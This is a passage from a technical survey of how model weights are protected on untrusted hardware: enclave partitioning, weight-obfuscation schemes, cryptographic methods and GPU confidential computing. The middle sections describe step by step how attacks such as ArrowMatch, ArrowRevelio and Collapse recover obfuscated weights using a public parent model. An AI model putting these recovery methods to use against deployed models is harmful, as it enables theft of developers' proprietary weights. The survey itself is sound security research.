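Wang, Dong and colleagues found that scaling and shuffling the columns of $W$ leaves each column's direction unchanged, and that a thief could use this to undo both steps. Their scheme, ArrowCloak, first combines the columns at random to make a secret column, and adds a different multiple of it to each column of $W$. It then scales and shuffles the columns as in the example.

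A developer who uses a fixed key can obfuscate the weights before shipping them, and the enclave needs only the key and any values it has to correct. If the key is refreshed, the enclave must transform the original weights again each time. Refreshing is meant to prevent a thief from collecting many observations made under the same key, although Zhou and colleagues found that comparing several versions of a matrix can make recovery easier.

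These schemes are meant to leave the device's owner no better off than a customer with only black-box access. They achieve this against a thief who simply copies the GPU's memory. Zhou and colleagues gave an attacker the obfuscated weights of BERT-Base, a small language model, and a little training data for judging whether film reviews were positive. The attacker's models were right between 49% and 54% of the time, about as good as guessing, while the original was right 93% of the time. Starting from the public version of BERT-Base would have given the attacker 58%. The researchers also showed that a cleverer attacker could recover nearly all of the original's accuracy.

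### What the protection costs to run

Wang, Dong and colleagues timed several designs, in milliseconds per input, on a PC with SGX and an ordinary GPU. Slalom leaves the weights unprotected, so its result shows how much time the partition adds without weight obfuscation.

| Design | ViT-Base (images) | GPT2-Base | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in SGX | 778 | 1,779 | 23,290 |
| ArrowCloak | 324 | 725 | 6,394 |
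| ShadowNet | 305 | 670 | 6,042 |
| TSQP | 230 | 493 | 4,382 |
| Slalom | 227 | 485 | 4,341 |

ArrowCloak was 2.4 to 3.6 times as fast as running the whole model in SGX, with the largest gain on the largest model. It added 42% to 50% to Slalom's running time, while TSQP's secret scaling added almost nothing. ShadowNet, an earlier system from Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), combines scaling and shuffling with a dense mask. It avoids the usual overhead by having the GPU help compute the mask's contribution, which exposes information about the mask to the GPU.

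These are useful savings over running everything in the enclave, but processing is still slow. GPT2-XL has only 1.5 billion parameters, and with ArrowCloak it took more than six seconds per input. The PC's processor dated from 2017 and its GPU from 2016, so newer machines should be faster. The GPU's calculations took 16% of ArrowCloak's time, while recovering the outputs in the enclave took 41%.

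A prototype that Zhou and colleagues built in 2026 was even less balanced. One BERT-Base block, consisting of an attention part and the processing that follows it, took 0.92 seconds with ArrowCloak and 0.86 seconds with the general form. BERT-Base has 12 blocks, so a pass through the whole model would take about 11 seconds with ArrowCloak. In each ArrowCloak block, the time went on:

- 461 milliseconds for recovering the outputs;
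- 390 milliseconds for moving data between the enclave and the GPU;
- 67 milliseconds for obfuscating the weights, which the enclave repeats only when it refreshes the key;
- 6 milliseconds for the GPU's calculations.

Much of this overhead probably comes from the prototype, which runs Python inside the enclave and passes data to the GPU through a general-purpose software channel. The system built by Wang, Dong and colleagues took only 0.73 seconds to run a complete model with the same architecture, though perhaps on shorter inputs. A faster GPU would barely help either system, because the enclave must receive the result of every protected multiplication before the model can continue, and its own work is slow even though it involves far fewer operations than the GPU's. Xiong and colleagues report a smaller slowdown for LoRO, which takes 1.49 times the normal running time on average.

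Wang, Guan and colleagues, who propose another scheme in *SLIM*, say that existing designs with security guarantees are slow because they exchange data with the enclave frequently, and that the fast ones are insecure.

### Letting the enclave use the accelerator

Wang, Shi and colleagues avoid obfuscation by giving TrustZone temporary control of the NPU. Their system, TZ-LLM, keeps the weights encrypted in ordinary storage and decrypts them only into secure memory. Because a model uses its layers in a fixed order, the enclave can start calculating with the first layers while still loading the rest. The ordinary operating system continues to schedule the NPU's jobs, but it hands the chip to the enclave for each protected job. As a result, the enclave needs only about 1,000 lines of code to run the NPU, compared with more than 60,000 for a full driver and the parts of the system it depends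 on.

Compared with an unprotected version that used the same loading technique, this protection added an average of 5% to 28% to the wait for the first token on the same board, depending on the model and the test. It slowed the rest of the answer by 1% to 5%. These slowdowns are far smaller than those of the obfuscation schemes, and the NPU can use the original weights because the rest of the device cannot read the memory that holds them.

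TZ-LLM requires changes to the device's operating system and the software inside TrustZone. A phone maker that ships its own model could make these changes, but the developer of an ordinary app cannot. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) note in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that mature enclaves on GPUs are largely confined to recent NVIDIA server chips. A developer who wants to put a large model on a customer's existing workstation therefore has to choose between a slow enclave, obfuscation, and trusting the customer.

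## How obfuscated weights have been recovered

A thief who copies obfuscated weights from the GPU and runs them unchanged gets a model that does little better than guessing. The successful attacks also use the public model that the developer started from. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers often download an open model and fine-tune it on their own data. The thief can download the same open model, called the "public parent", and compare its weights with the stolen ones.

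### Filling the gaps from the parent

*No Privacy Left Outside* used the public parent model to attack early partitions that left most of the protected model exposed on the GPU. The attacker copies the parent and replaces its layers with those the GPU exposes, keeping the parent's weights for the hidden layers. The attacker then sends the protected model fewer than 1% as many inputs as its training set contains and fine-tunes the copy on the answers.

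The researchers tried this on five designs. The table shows how often the stolen copy of ResNet18, an image classifier, chose the correct category for a photograph, out of 100.

| What the enclave protected | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% |
| The last layer (DarkneTZ) | 70.1% |
| The first four layers (Serdab) | 78.0% |
| The largest 1% of the weights (Magnitude) | 74.8% |
| A random 20% of the layers (Soter) | 79.3% |
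| The non-linear layers, with the other weights obfuscated (ShadowNet) | 78.5% |
| The whole model | 15.4% |

Across twelve combinations of model and task, attacks on ShadowNet were on average as successful as attacks on an unprotected model. The researchers recovered 95% of ShadowNet's obfuscated weights by using the parent model as a guide.

Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so every exposed layer carries some of what the model learned from the private data. Moving more layers into the enclave helps, but a developer cannot tell in advance how many to move. To make the attack on one small network no more effective than an attack on a fully protected model, the enclave had to do all of the computation for two image datasets and 39% of it for two others.

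### Matching columns by direction

Later schemes obfuscate nearly all the weights, but scaling and shuffling leave the direction of each column unchanged. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang and colleagues used this in an attack called ArrowMatch.

The attack works because fine-tuning hardly changes the directions either. To compare two columns $a$ and $b$, the attacker computes

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

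which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Wang and colleagues measured the distance from 1. A fine-tuned column was on average 0.0006 away from its own original in the parent, and 0.80 away from the next closest column.

In the previous section's example, the enclave turned the columns (1, 2) and (3, −1) into (15, −5) and (2, 4). Suppose the parent's columns are (1.1, 1.9) and (2.9, −1.1). The exposed column (15, −5) has a cosine of 0.20 with the first and 0.999 with the second, so it belongs in second place. To undo the scaling, the attacker assumes that fine-tuning left the column's length about the same. The parent's column has length 3.10 and the exposed one 15.81, so multiplying the exposed column by 3.10/15.81 gives (2.94, −0.98), close to the true (3, −1). A little fine-tuning on the protected model's answers corrects most of the remaining error.

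Wang and colleagues attacked five schemes, including Soter, TSQP, TransLinkGuard and ShadowNet, and restored at least 99.98% of the columns to their original positions. The recovered copies of GPT2-XL classified film reviews correctly 94.7% to 95.2% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the original weights and 67.0% for an attacker with only black-box access.

TSQP includes extra training that moves the model's weights away from its parent's. In one test, this limited the recovered copy to a score of 73%, compared with 81% for the true weights, but it usually made much less difference. Moving the weights further from the parent's makes the model less accurate.

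### Removing a shared mask

Wang and colleagues designed ArrowCloak's mask to hide these directions, and ArrowMatch did only 10% better against it, on average, than an attacker with black-box access.

About a year later, Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak with an attack called ArrowRevelio, described in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. They noticed that the mask is always a multiple of one secret column, so it shifts every column along the same line. If the secret column were (0, 0, 1), the mask would change only the third entry of each column, and an attacker could ignore that entry and match columns by the others. For any other secret column, the attacker can do the same after rotating the coordinates.

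To do this, the attacker has to find the secret column's direction. ArrowCloak makes this column by adding up many columns of the matrix, so it is large, and the exposed columns vary much more along its direction than along any other. The singular-value calculation that revealed the width of OpenAI's models also finds this direction. In tests on three models, the estimate was never off by more than 0.032 degrees. The attacker removes the direction from both the exposed matrix and the parent, matches what is left, and then calculates how much of the secret column to subtract from each exposed column.

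The whole attack took 11.5 seconds on BERT-Base. It needs only one obfuscated version of the weights, with no queries or training data. In six tests it matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns. The copies of three classifiers came within 1.6 percentage points of the originals' accuracy. Copies of an image generator were less exact: their images had the right main subject but differed in details such as accessories and backgrounds.

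A defender can use more secret columns, so that less of each weight column stays clean. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-Base with film reviews. The last column of the table below compares how much arithmetic the enclave does to remove the mask with how much it would do if it ran all the protected multiplications itself.

| Secret columns | Copy gives the same answer as the original | Enclave's arithmetic |
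|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

There are only two possible answers, so 48% agreement is no better than chance, and 512 secret columns do protect the model. But with that many, using the GPU has little or no advantage over running the whole model in the enclave.

### Collapse: an attack on all four transformations

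In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues introduced Collapse, an attack on the general form $(W + S + L)D\Pi$. They argue that every part of this formula leaves the directions of the original columns largely exposed. Scaling ($D$) and permutation ($\Pi$) never mix columns, so each exposed column still comes from a single original. A sparse mask ($S$) that changes 1% of entries alters about eight in a column of 768, which barely changes the column's direction. A low-rank mask ($L$) with two secret columns can disturb only two of the 768 independent directions. These weaknesses are hard to avoid because the enclave must be able to undo the changes with little computation.

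Each key refresh gives the GPU the same matrix with its columns in a new order. The attacker can line up two versions by counting independent directions. In BERT-Base, for example, each mask has two secret columns. Suppose the attacker picks 80 columns from each version. If both sets come from the same 80 originals, the 160 exposed columns contain 84 independent directions, 80 from the originals and two from each version's mask. The count rises to 85 if the sets have only 79 originals in common.

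The attacker starts with random sets of columns, which share enough originals about 94% of the time, and swaps columns one at a time to bring the count down to 84. Then the attacker drops one column from each set. The two dropped columns came from the same original if the count falls to 83, and from different originals if it stays at 84. The attacker places the remaining columns with the same kind of test.

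**Removing the low-rank mask.** The attacker now takes two aligned versions and picks two separate groups of columns. The groups contain different original columns but share the same mask directions, so any direction common to both groups belongs to the mask. Deleting those directions removes the mask, but also part of the original columns. A second pair of versions has different masks, so different parts are missing. With all four versions, the attacker can solve for the mask on each column and subtract it.

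**Matching to the parent.** This leaves the original columns in an unknown order and at unknown scales, with the sparse mask still in place. The attacker matches the columns to the parent's by direction and adjusts their lengths, as in ArrowMatch. The sparse mask probably changed the entries that differ unusually from the parent's, so the attacker replaces them with the parent's values. Finally, the attacker fine-tunes the copy on at most 1% as much labelled data as the developer used.

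Zhou and colleagues checked each stage on BERT-Base with all four transformations applied. On average over three runs, they aligned every column, recovered the low-rank mask with 99.97% similarity, matched every column to the parent and found 99.2% of the entries that the sparse mask had changed.

The main test covered four models with 86 million to 1.5 billion parameters, five published schemes and the general form. Over ten combinations of model and task, the copies averaged between 90.0% and 90.6% accuracy, depending on the scheme, compared with 91.1% for the true weights. An attacker with only black-box access, who therefore fine-tuned the public parent on the same small amount of data, averaged 62.5%.

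Each result comes from a single run, so differences of about a point between schemes mean little. But the copy beat the black-box attacker by at least 16 points in all 60 cases, which is too consistent to be luck.

A more serious limitation is that in every task the model chooses from a fixed set of labels, and a copy with small errors can still choose correctly. Zhou and colleagues did not test long answers, where an early mistake can affect everything after it. The nearly exact recovery at each stage suggests that the copies would write well too, at least for models of this size.

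Zhou and colleagues also outline an attack for the case where the enclave refreshes the sparse mask along with the rest of the key, but they report no test of it. Keeping the key fixed would stop Collapse from removing a low-rank mask, because Collapse needs more than one version of the obfuscated weights. It would not protect ArrowCloak, because ArrowRevelio needs only one version.

### Mixing rows and columns

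Zhou and colleagues also propose a scheme meant to resist Collapse. It combines columns in pairs, so that no exposed column points in the direction of a single original. For example, if the original columns are (1, 2) and (3, −1), the enclave might send the GPU their sum, (4, 1), and the first plus twice the second, (7, 0). For the input (1, 1), the GPU then returns (5, 7), and the enclave recovers the true outputs as 2·5 − 7 = 3 and 7 − 5 = 2. The scheme also mixes the rows in a similar way, mixes the entries of the input to match, and keeps the sparse and low-rank masks.

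The extra mixing adds little running time. One BERT-Base block took 0.90 seconds in the researchers' prototype, about the same as with ArrowCloak. The table gives the accuracy of the attacker's model in per cent.

| Model and task | Black-box access only | Collapse on the general form | Collapse on the extended scheme | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, photographs | 68.4 | 90.6 | 53.4 | 90.4 |
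| BERT-Base, inference (MNLI) | 45.8 | 83.7 | 35.9 | 84.7 |
| BERT-Base, film reviews | 58.2 | 93.4 | 60.0 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, inference | 66.4 | 83.4 | 67.0 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, questions (QNLI) | 62.1 | 89.8 | 70.8 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, film reviews | 51.2 | 92.4 | 66.9 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, inference | 72.4 | 89.3 | 74.7 | 91.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, questions | 67.6 | 92.3 | 67.5 | 93.8 |
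| Qwen2.5-1.5B, film reviews | 69.5 | 94.9 | 64.0 | 96.7 |

On average, Collapse did no better against the extended scheme than black-box access. That average slightly overstates the scheme's protection because it includes cases where the obfuscated weights made the attacker's model worse. A real thief would discard those weights and start from the public parent. The better of the two results in each row averages 65.6%, compared with 62.4% for black-box access alone. Some of that gap may be chance, but the 16-point gain on Qwen2.5-0.5B with film reviews is worth re-examining.

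Zhou and colleagues say they ran Collapse unchanged and tried no attack adapted to the new scheme. An adapted attack seems worth trying, because two mixed columns still lie in the same plane as the two originals. An attacker might therefore match planes instead of directions, though the mixing of the rows would make this harder. GroupCover, an older and slower scheme, also mixes columns in groups. Zhou and colleagues point out that it groups columns by how close they are, so the public parent may help an attacker guess the groups.

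### If there is no public parent

Liu and colleagues attacked a protected GPT-2 model using either its actual parent or an independently trained GPT-2, to test how much their attack depends on having the right parent.

| Model used for matching | Columns matched correctly | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| The actual parent | 100% | 91.1% |
| Independently trained GPT-2 | 0.09% | 51.8% |

A model with the same architecture is therefore useless unless the victim model descends from it. An attacker who is unsure of the parent can try several candidates, because the right one produces much clearer matches. The best match for a column scored 0.80 higher than the second-best on average with the actual parent, compared with 0.009 with the other model.

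Wang and colleagues suggest that the simpler schemes may be good enough for a model trained from scratch. This is plausible but untested. The first two stages of Collapse don't use the parent, so they could still remove a low-rank mask and leave the thief with the original columns, out of order and at the wrong scales. The thief might then find another way to sort them, perhaps from how neighbouring layers fit together.

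These attacks steal only the benefit of fine-tuning, because anyone can already download the parent. That benefit can be worth a lot to the company that paid for the private data, but it is worth much less than a whole model. A thief would gain more from a model that a developer trained from scratch and never published, but there is hardly any evidence about how well obfuscation would protect one. Such a developer would also have to be careful about later releases, because an attacker could use a published earlier version of the model as the parent.

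A public parent can also help the defender. *No Privacy Left Outside* proposes TEESlice, a design in which the developer leaves the parent's weights unchanged and unhidden on the GPU, since they are already public. The developer then trains small additional pieces on the private data, and these run entirely inside the enclave. Attacks on TEESlice reached 1.23 times the accuracy of black-box access on average, compared with 3.8 to 4.3 times for the five earlier designs. TEESlice cannot protect a finished model, because the developer has to train the model this way from the start.

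### What "secure" means without a proof

Designers mostly called these schemes secure because the attacks they tried had failed. Xiong and colleagues reported a relative attack accuracy of 0.94 for LoRO, against at least 3.37 for earlier schemes. Less than a year later, Collapse produced copies of LoRO-protected models that averaged 90.6%, almost as good as the true weights.

Wang and colleagues argued mathematically that recovering ArrowCloak's weights amounts to solving "learning with errors", a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Liu and colleagues found that the argument runs in the wrong direction. A proof would have to show that anyone who broke ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. The argument instead rewrites ArrowCloak to look like that problem, which does not rule out an easier way to break it.

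Zhou and colleagues define a scheme as secure if no efficient method lets an attacker with a fixed number of obfuscated versions and labelled examples produce a copy whose accuracy is within five percentage points of the original's. They do not claim that their own scheme meets this standard.

Until someone proves a scheme secure, the evidence for its security is that attacks on it have failed, and that evidence is stronger the longer and harder people have tried. The cipher AES has no complete proof of security either, but cryptographers have been attacking it in public for more than twenty years. The extended scheme has faced only one attack, which was designed for its predecessors.

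A developer also cannot repair the protection on copies it no longer controls. A thief can copy the obfuscated weights now and wait for a better attack.

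## What cryptography can guarantee and what it costs

None of the weight transformations in the last two sections comes with a valid proof that it hides the weights. Cryptographers have studied the more general problem of whether anyone can hand over a working program without revealing how it works since at least 2001. They have also developed ways of computing with hidden numbers that do come with proofs, but these methods make a language model thousands of times slower.

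### Why no method can hide every program

An obfuscator turns a program $P$ into a program $O(P)$ that gives the same answers but is meant to be unreadable. Under the strongest definition, virtual black-box obfuscation, having $O(P)$ is no better than being able to send queries to $P$. For every efficient attacker $A$ who studies the obfuscated program, there must be an efficient simulator $S$ that only sends queries and does almost as well at answering any yes-or-no question about $P$:

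$$\bigl|\Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] - \Pr[S^{P} = 1]\bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

Here 1 means "yes" and $\varepsilon$ is too small to matter.

In 2001 Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no obfuscator can meet this definition for every program. The proof starts with two programs that contain the same two long secret strings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

- $C$ returns $\beta$ if its input is $\alpha$, and 0 for any other input.
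- $D$ takes another program as its input, runs it on $\alpha$, and returns 1 if the result is $\beta$ and 0 otherwise.

Anyone who has working code for both programs, however scrambled, can run $D$ on $C$'s code and get a 1. Someone who can only send queries cannot do this. Unless they guess $\alpha$, which is practically impossible if it is 128 bits long, they cannot tell $C$ from a program that always returns 0, for which $D$ would return 0. The code therefore reveals a fact that the answers to queries do not. Barak and colleagues then combined $C$ and $D$ into a single program that no obfuscator can protect.

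A developer therefore cannot hope for a tool that perfectly hides every network. Accepting small errors in the answers would not help, because Barak and colleagues extended the theorem to obfuscators that only approximately preserve a program's behaviour. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they also extended it to TC⁰, a class of shallow circuits whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are 1, much as a simple neuron does.

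The theorem does not show that any particular language model is impossible to hide. Barak and colleagues designed their program to reveal a secret when someone runs it on its own code, and developers don't train language models to do that. A method that works for ordinary networks may exist, but it would need its own proof. Obfuscating a single linear layer would protect nothing, because its outputs already reveal its weights.

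### A weaker promise

Barak and colleagues also proposed a more modest aim, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and always give the same answers, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. As *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) explains, an obfuscator with unlimited time can achieve this by searching through all programs of that size and outputting the first one, in a fixed order, that gives the right answers. Both originals then lead to the same obfuscated program.

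Indistinguishability obfuscation does not guarantee that a thief can't recover working weights. If a developer reorders the neurons in a network and moves their weights with them, the network gives the same answers. The obfuscation would hide which order the developer used, but a thief could use the weights in any order. However, *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) summarises a result by Goldwasser and Rothblum showing that an efficient obfuscator of this kind hides as much as any obfuscator can. It would therefore hide the weights if any obfuscator could, but nobody knows whether that is possible.

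In any case, the overhead makes this kind of obfuscation impractical for now. According to the same summary, early constructions turned a program of size $s$ into one of size about $s^{10.92}$, which later work reduced to $s^5$. Ignoring constants, $s^5$ growth would turn a program with 1,000 steps into one with $10^{15}$, and one multiplication by the 67-million-weight matrix in the first section into about $10^{39}$ steps. Recent constructions enlarge programs much less in theory, some almost in proportion to the size of the program and of a proof that the two versions are equivalent. But these growth rates don't include the computation needed for each step, and a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion additions and multiplications per token. No published work has obfuscated a useful language model this way.

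### Multiplying an encrypted number

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy version, the secret key is a number $s$, and all arithmetic wraps around at 10,000. To encrypt a message $m$, the key's owner picks a random $a$ and a small error $e$, and sends $a$ together with

$$b = as + 100m + e$$

With $s = 37$, $m = 2$, $a = 123$ and $e = 1$, the server receives (123, 4752). To multiply the hidden 2 by a weight of 3, the server multiplies both numbers by 3, which gives (369, 4256) after wrapping around. The key's owner calculates 4256 − 369·37, which wraps around to 603. Dividing by 100 and rounding gives 6.

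Without the errors, anyone who knew a few messages could solve for the key. But the error in the example has grown from 1 to 3, and after enough multiplications it would be too large for the message to be recovered. Before that happens, the server has to run a slow procedure called bootstrapping, which makes room for more multiplications without using the secret key. Bootstrapping took 59% of the time in the GPU tests in *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026). Since the server can only add and multiply, it also has to replace functions such as the softmax with approximations. These barely changed Llama-3-8B's score on a language test, which was 71.6% with the approximations and 71.3% without them.

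In this arrangement the user holds the key, and the weight of 3 is not encrypted. The server cannot read the user's data, but anyone who breaks into the server can copy the weights.

To hide the weights from the server as well, the developer has to encrypt them. The server then multiplies two encrypted numbers, $(a_1, b_1)$ and $(a_2, b_2)$, using the fact that

$$(b_1 - a_1s)(b_2 - a_2s) = b_1b_2 - (a_1b_2 + a_2b_1)s + a_1a_2s^2$$

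To multiply two encrypted values, $(a_1, b_1)$ and $(a_2, b_2)$, the server calculates $b_1b_2$, $a_1b_2 + a_2b_1$ and $a_1a_2$ without knowing the secret key $s$. It then uses an extra public key to turn these three results back into a pair, which makes each multiplication slower. Encryption also increases storage. The weights of Llama-3-8B take up hundreds of gigabytes in the format that Yu and colleagues use, and encrypting them would roughly double that, because each encrypted value has two parts.

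Someone also has to decrypt the answers. If the developer holds the key, the developer has to take part in every reply. A customer who holds the key can decrypt the encrypted weights if they obtain them.

### Multiplying with shares

Secure multi-party computation relies on several servers that do not collude. The owner of a number splits it into random shares that add up to it, and gives one share to each server. Suppose two servers must multiply a weight $w = 7$ by an input $x = 5$, with all arithmetic wrapping around at 100. A trusted dealer has already chosen random numbers $a = 4$ and $b = 9$, calculated $c = ab = 36$, and split all three between the servers in the same way.

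| | $w = 7$ | $x = 5$ | $a = 4$ | $b = 9$ | $c = 36$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1's share | 62 | 88 | 71 | 50 | 80 |
| Server 2's share | 45 | 17 | 33 | 59 | 56 |

The servers subtract their shares and publish the results, which reveals $d = w - a = 3$ and $f = x - b = -4$. Because $a$ and $b$ are random, these differences say nothing about the weight or the input. The servers then use

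$$wx = df + db + af + c$$

Each server computes the last three terms from its own shares, and one of them adds $df$. Server 1 ends up with 34 and server 2 with 1. These add up to 35, which is 7·5, but neither server has had access to 7, 5 or 35.

The dealer has to supply new random numbers for every multiplication. If two weights used the same $a$, subtracting one published difference from the other would reveal the difference between the weights. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) forbids reuse in its system for the same reason.

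### Whom the weights are hidden from

| Arrangement | Who can decrypt | State of the weights on the server | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption of the user's data | The user | Readable | The data from the server |
| Homomorphic encryption of data and weights | Whoever holds the key, usually the developer | Encrypted | Both from the server |
| Two-party computation between user and developer | Neither party alone | Readable | The data from the developer |
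| Computation between independent servers, with weights shared | The servers together | Split into random shares | Both from any one server |

Research papers often describe their systems as protecting both the user's data and the model. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) found this claim for 49 of 62 systems. But in these papers, "model privacy" means hiding the weights from the customer, which an ordinary API already does. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that in current two-party protocols, the server calculates with its own unencrypted weights.

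These systems could still protect weights indirectly. If customers who refuse to send their data to an outside server could send it encrypted, the developer would not have to ship them the model.

### How slow it is

An A100 GPU can read about 2 terabytes per second from its memory, so it needs about 8 milliseconds to read the 16 gigabytes of weights in an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. That is roughly how long it takes to generate one token. The table compares this time with the figures for Cachemir, the system in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026), and three older systems that Das and colleagues reviewed.

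| System | Method | Parameters | Time per token | Data exchanged per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | None | 8 billion | About 0.01 seconds | A few bytes |
| Cachemir (2026) | Homomorphic encryption | 8 billion | 97 seconds | Encrypted input and output |
| Kanpak and Unat (2026) | Homomorphic encryption | 0.12 billion | 544 seconds | None until the whole answer is ready |
| BumbleBee (2025) | Two parties, mixed methods | 7 billion | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB |
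| SIGMA (2024) | Two parties and a dealer | 7 billion | 23 seconds | 12 GB, plus 255 GB from the dealer |
| PUMA (2023) | Three servers | 7 billion | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB |

Cachemir is about ten thousand times slower than ordinary inference, even though it leaves the weights unencrypted. Its 97-second figure is an estimate based on the time for one of the model's 32 layers. A real run could take longer because the weights would not fit in the GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory.

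SIGMA's 23 seconds is the shortest time of those compared, but it excludes the dealer's work. Sending the dealer's 255 gigabytes of data over a 9.4-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than three and a half minutes, and each new token needs new data. Ma and colleagues made this approach 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast on smaller models and cut the dealer's data by 20% to 24%.

Reading a prompt is more efficient than writing an answer, because the server can process all its tokens together. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed an encrypted 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B in 21.6 seconds on eight GPUs.

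These comparisons are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of systems and found only one with directly comparable published results. They also found that the largest model run under full cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they project that each token would take between two minutes and several hours.

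### Do the underlying assumptions still hold?

Homomorphic encryption is secure only if nobody can efficiently recover the key from many pairs like (123, 4752), a problem called learning with errors (LWE). The fast schemes use a version called Ring-LWE, which replaces the single numbers with polynomials. This extra structure lets Yu and colleagues pack 32,768 numbers into one encrypted value.

In November 2026 Anthropic published an algorithm with which a quantum computer could solve some structured versions of the learning with errors (LWE) problem much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. Its running time is $n^{O(\log n)}$, where $n$ is the length of the polynomials involved, which grows far more slowly than an exponential. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that, in theory, Ring-LWE no longer counts as hard for quantum computers.

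The attack is not yet practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that it would take well over $2^{1000}$ quantum operations even against the weakest settings of the US encryption standard ML-KEM, but expects the attack to improve soon. Homomorphic encryption may be more exposed than the standards because the attack's advantage grows with $n$. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, gives lengths of 256 to 1,024 for the standards, while Yu and colleagues use 65,536. Neither assessment estimates how much computation the attack would take at that length.

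Attacks that run on ordinary computers have improved less. In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Smart used ChatGPT to derive an attack on Ring-LWE from that refutation, but *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) shows that the attack would beat existing ones only at astronomically large problem sizes. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) proves a running time of $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$ for some settings of LWE, the unstructured problem. That is barely below exponential, since $\ln\ln n$ is still under 2 when $n$ is 1,000.

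Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which CIRG counts as evidence in their favour. Switching to them would be a serious setback for encrypted language models, which would lose the structure that makes packing so efficient. Multiplication with shares is unaffected, since its security depends on fresh random numbers and on servers not colluding. Systems that combine it with homomorphic encryption still depend on lattices.

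### The answers remain readable

A thief who stole a perfectly obfuscated model could still run it without the developer's limits and filters. The thief could not fine-tune it in the usual way to remove its refusals, but could distil it into another model.

Encrypting the customer's data can even make the model easier to copy. Kanpak and Unat note that earlier homomorphic systems send a result back to the customer for every token. A customer who decrypts the scores for the whole vocabulary can use them to calculate the model's last layer. Kanpak and Unat's system avoids this by choosing each token under encryption. Because the queries are encrypted, the provider also can't search them for signs of distillation or filter out dangerous requests.

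For now, the slowness is also a defence, because at 97 seconds per token, the roughly 16 billion tokens in the campaign that Anthropic described would take one GPU about 49,000 years.

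## How GPU confidential computing protects weights

The cryptographic methods in the last section keep weights hidden during the calculation, but they make a model thousands of times slower. GPU confidential computing decrypts the weights first, so the GPU can run at close to normal speed, and relies on the hardware to prevent outside access to the decrypted copy. NVIDIA opened early access to this feature in July 2023 on the H100, a server GPU from its Hopper generation.

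NVIDIA has published only outlines of the design. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the rest. They modified the open-source parts of the driver (the software that controls the GPU), intercepted its messages to the GPU and compared them with NVIDIA's patents. They could not look inside the GPU, so parts of their account are inference.

### A virtual machine that its host cannot read

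Suppose a developer wants to run a model on a cloud company's H100. The developer encrypts the weight files and puts them in the company's ordinary storage, where a thief could not read them without the decryption key. A key management service holds that key and uses or releases it only for approved requests.

The cloud company then starts a confidential virtual machine, which runs inside a TEE on the server's main processor. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor creates a temporary key for each confidential virtual machine and uses it to encrypt the machine's data on the way to the memory chips. The hypervisor can start and stop the machine but can't read its memory. The processor also records a hash of the machine's initial software. A hash is a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single byte of that software.

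The H100 cannot provide confidential computing on its own. The cloud company assigns the GPU to a virtual machine, and the NVIDIA driver inside that machine sets it up.

### Starting the GPU

The H100 contains several small processors that manage the chip and do none of the model's arithmetic. Gu and colleagues describe their functions as follows.

| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the next processor's firmware |
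| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees on encryption keys with the driver |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Sets up protected memory, produces attestation reports, checks signed commands and wipes memory |
| Copy engines | Move data in and out of protected memory, decrypting or encrypting it on the way |

The FSP first runs code that NVIDIA built permanently into the chip. This code checks the signature on the FSP's own firmware. On some boards, a separate security chip also checks it. The driver then sends the FSP the first piece of firmware for the GSP. If NVIDIA's signature on that piece is valid, the FSP lets it run, and it loads and checks the rest. SEC2 starts last.

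The GPU will not run altered firmware, even if someone who controls the server tries to install it. An old firmware version with a known flaw would still have a genuine signature, so the developer also needs to check which version is running.

### The firewall and the protected memory

Normally, the server's administrator can read a GPU's memory over the PCIe bus and change the GPU's settings through its control registers. Confidential mode blocks most of this access.

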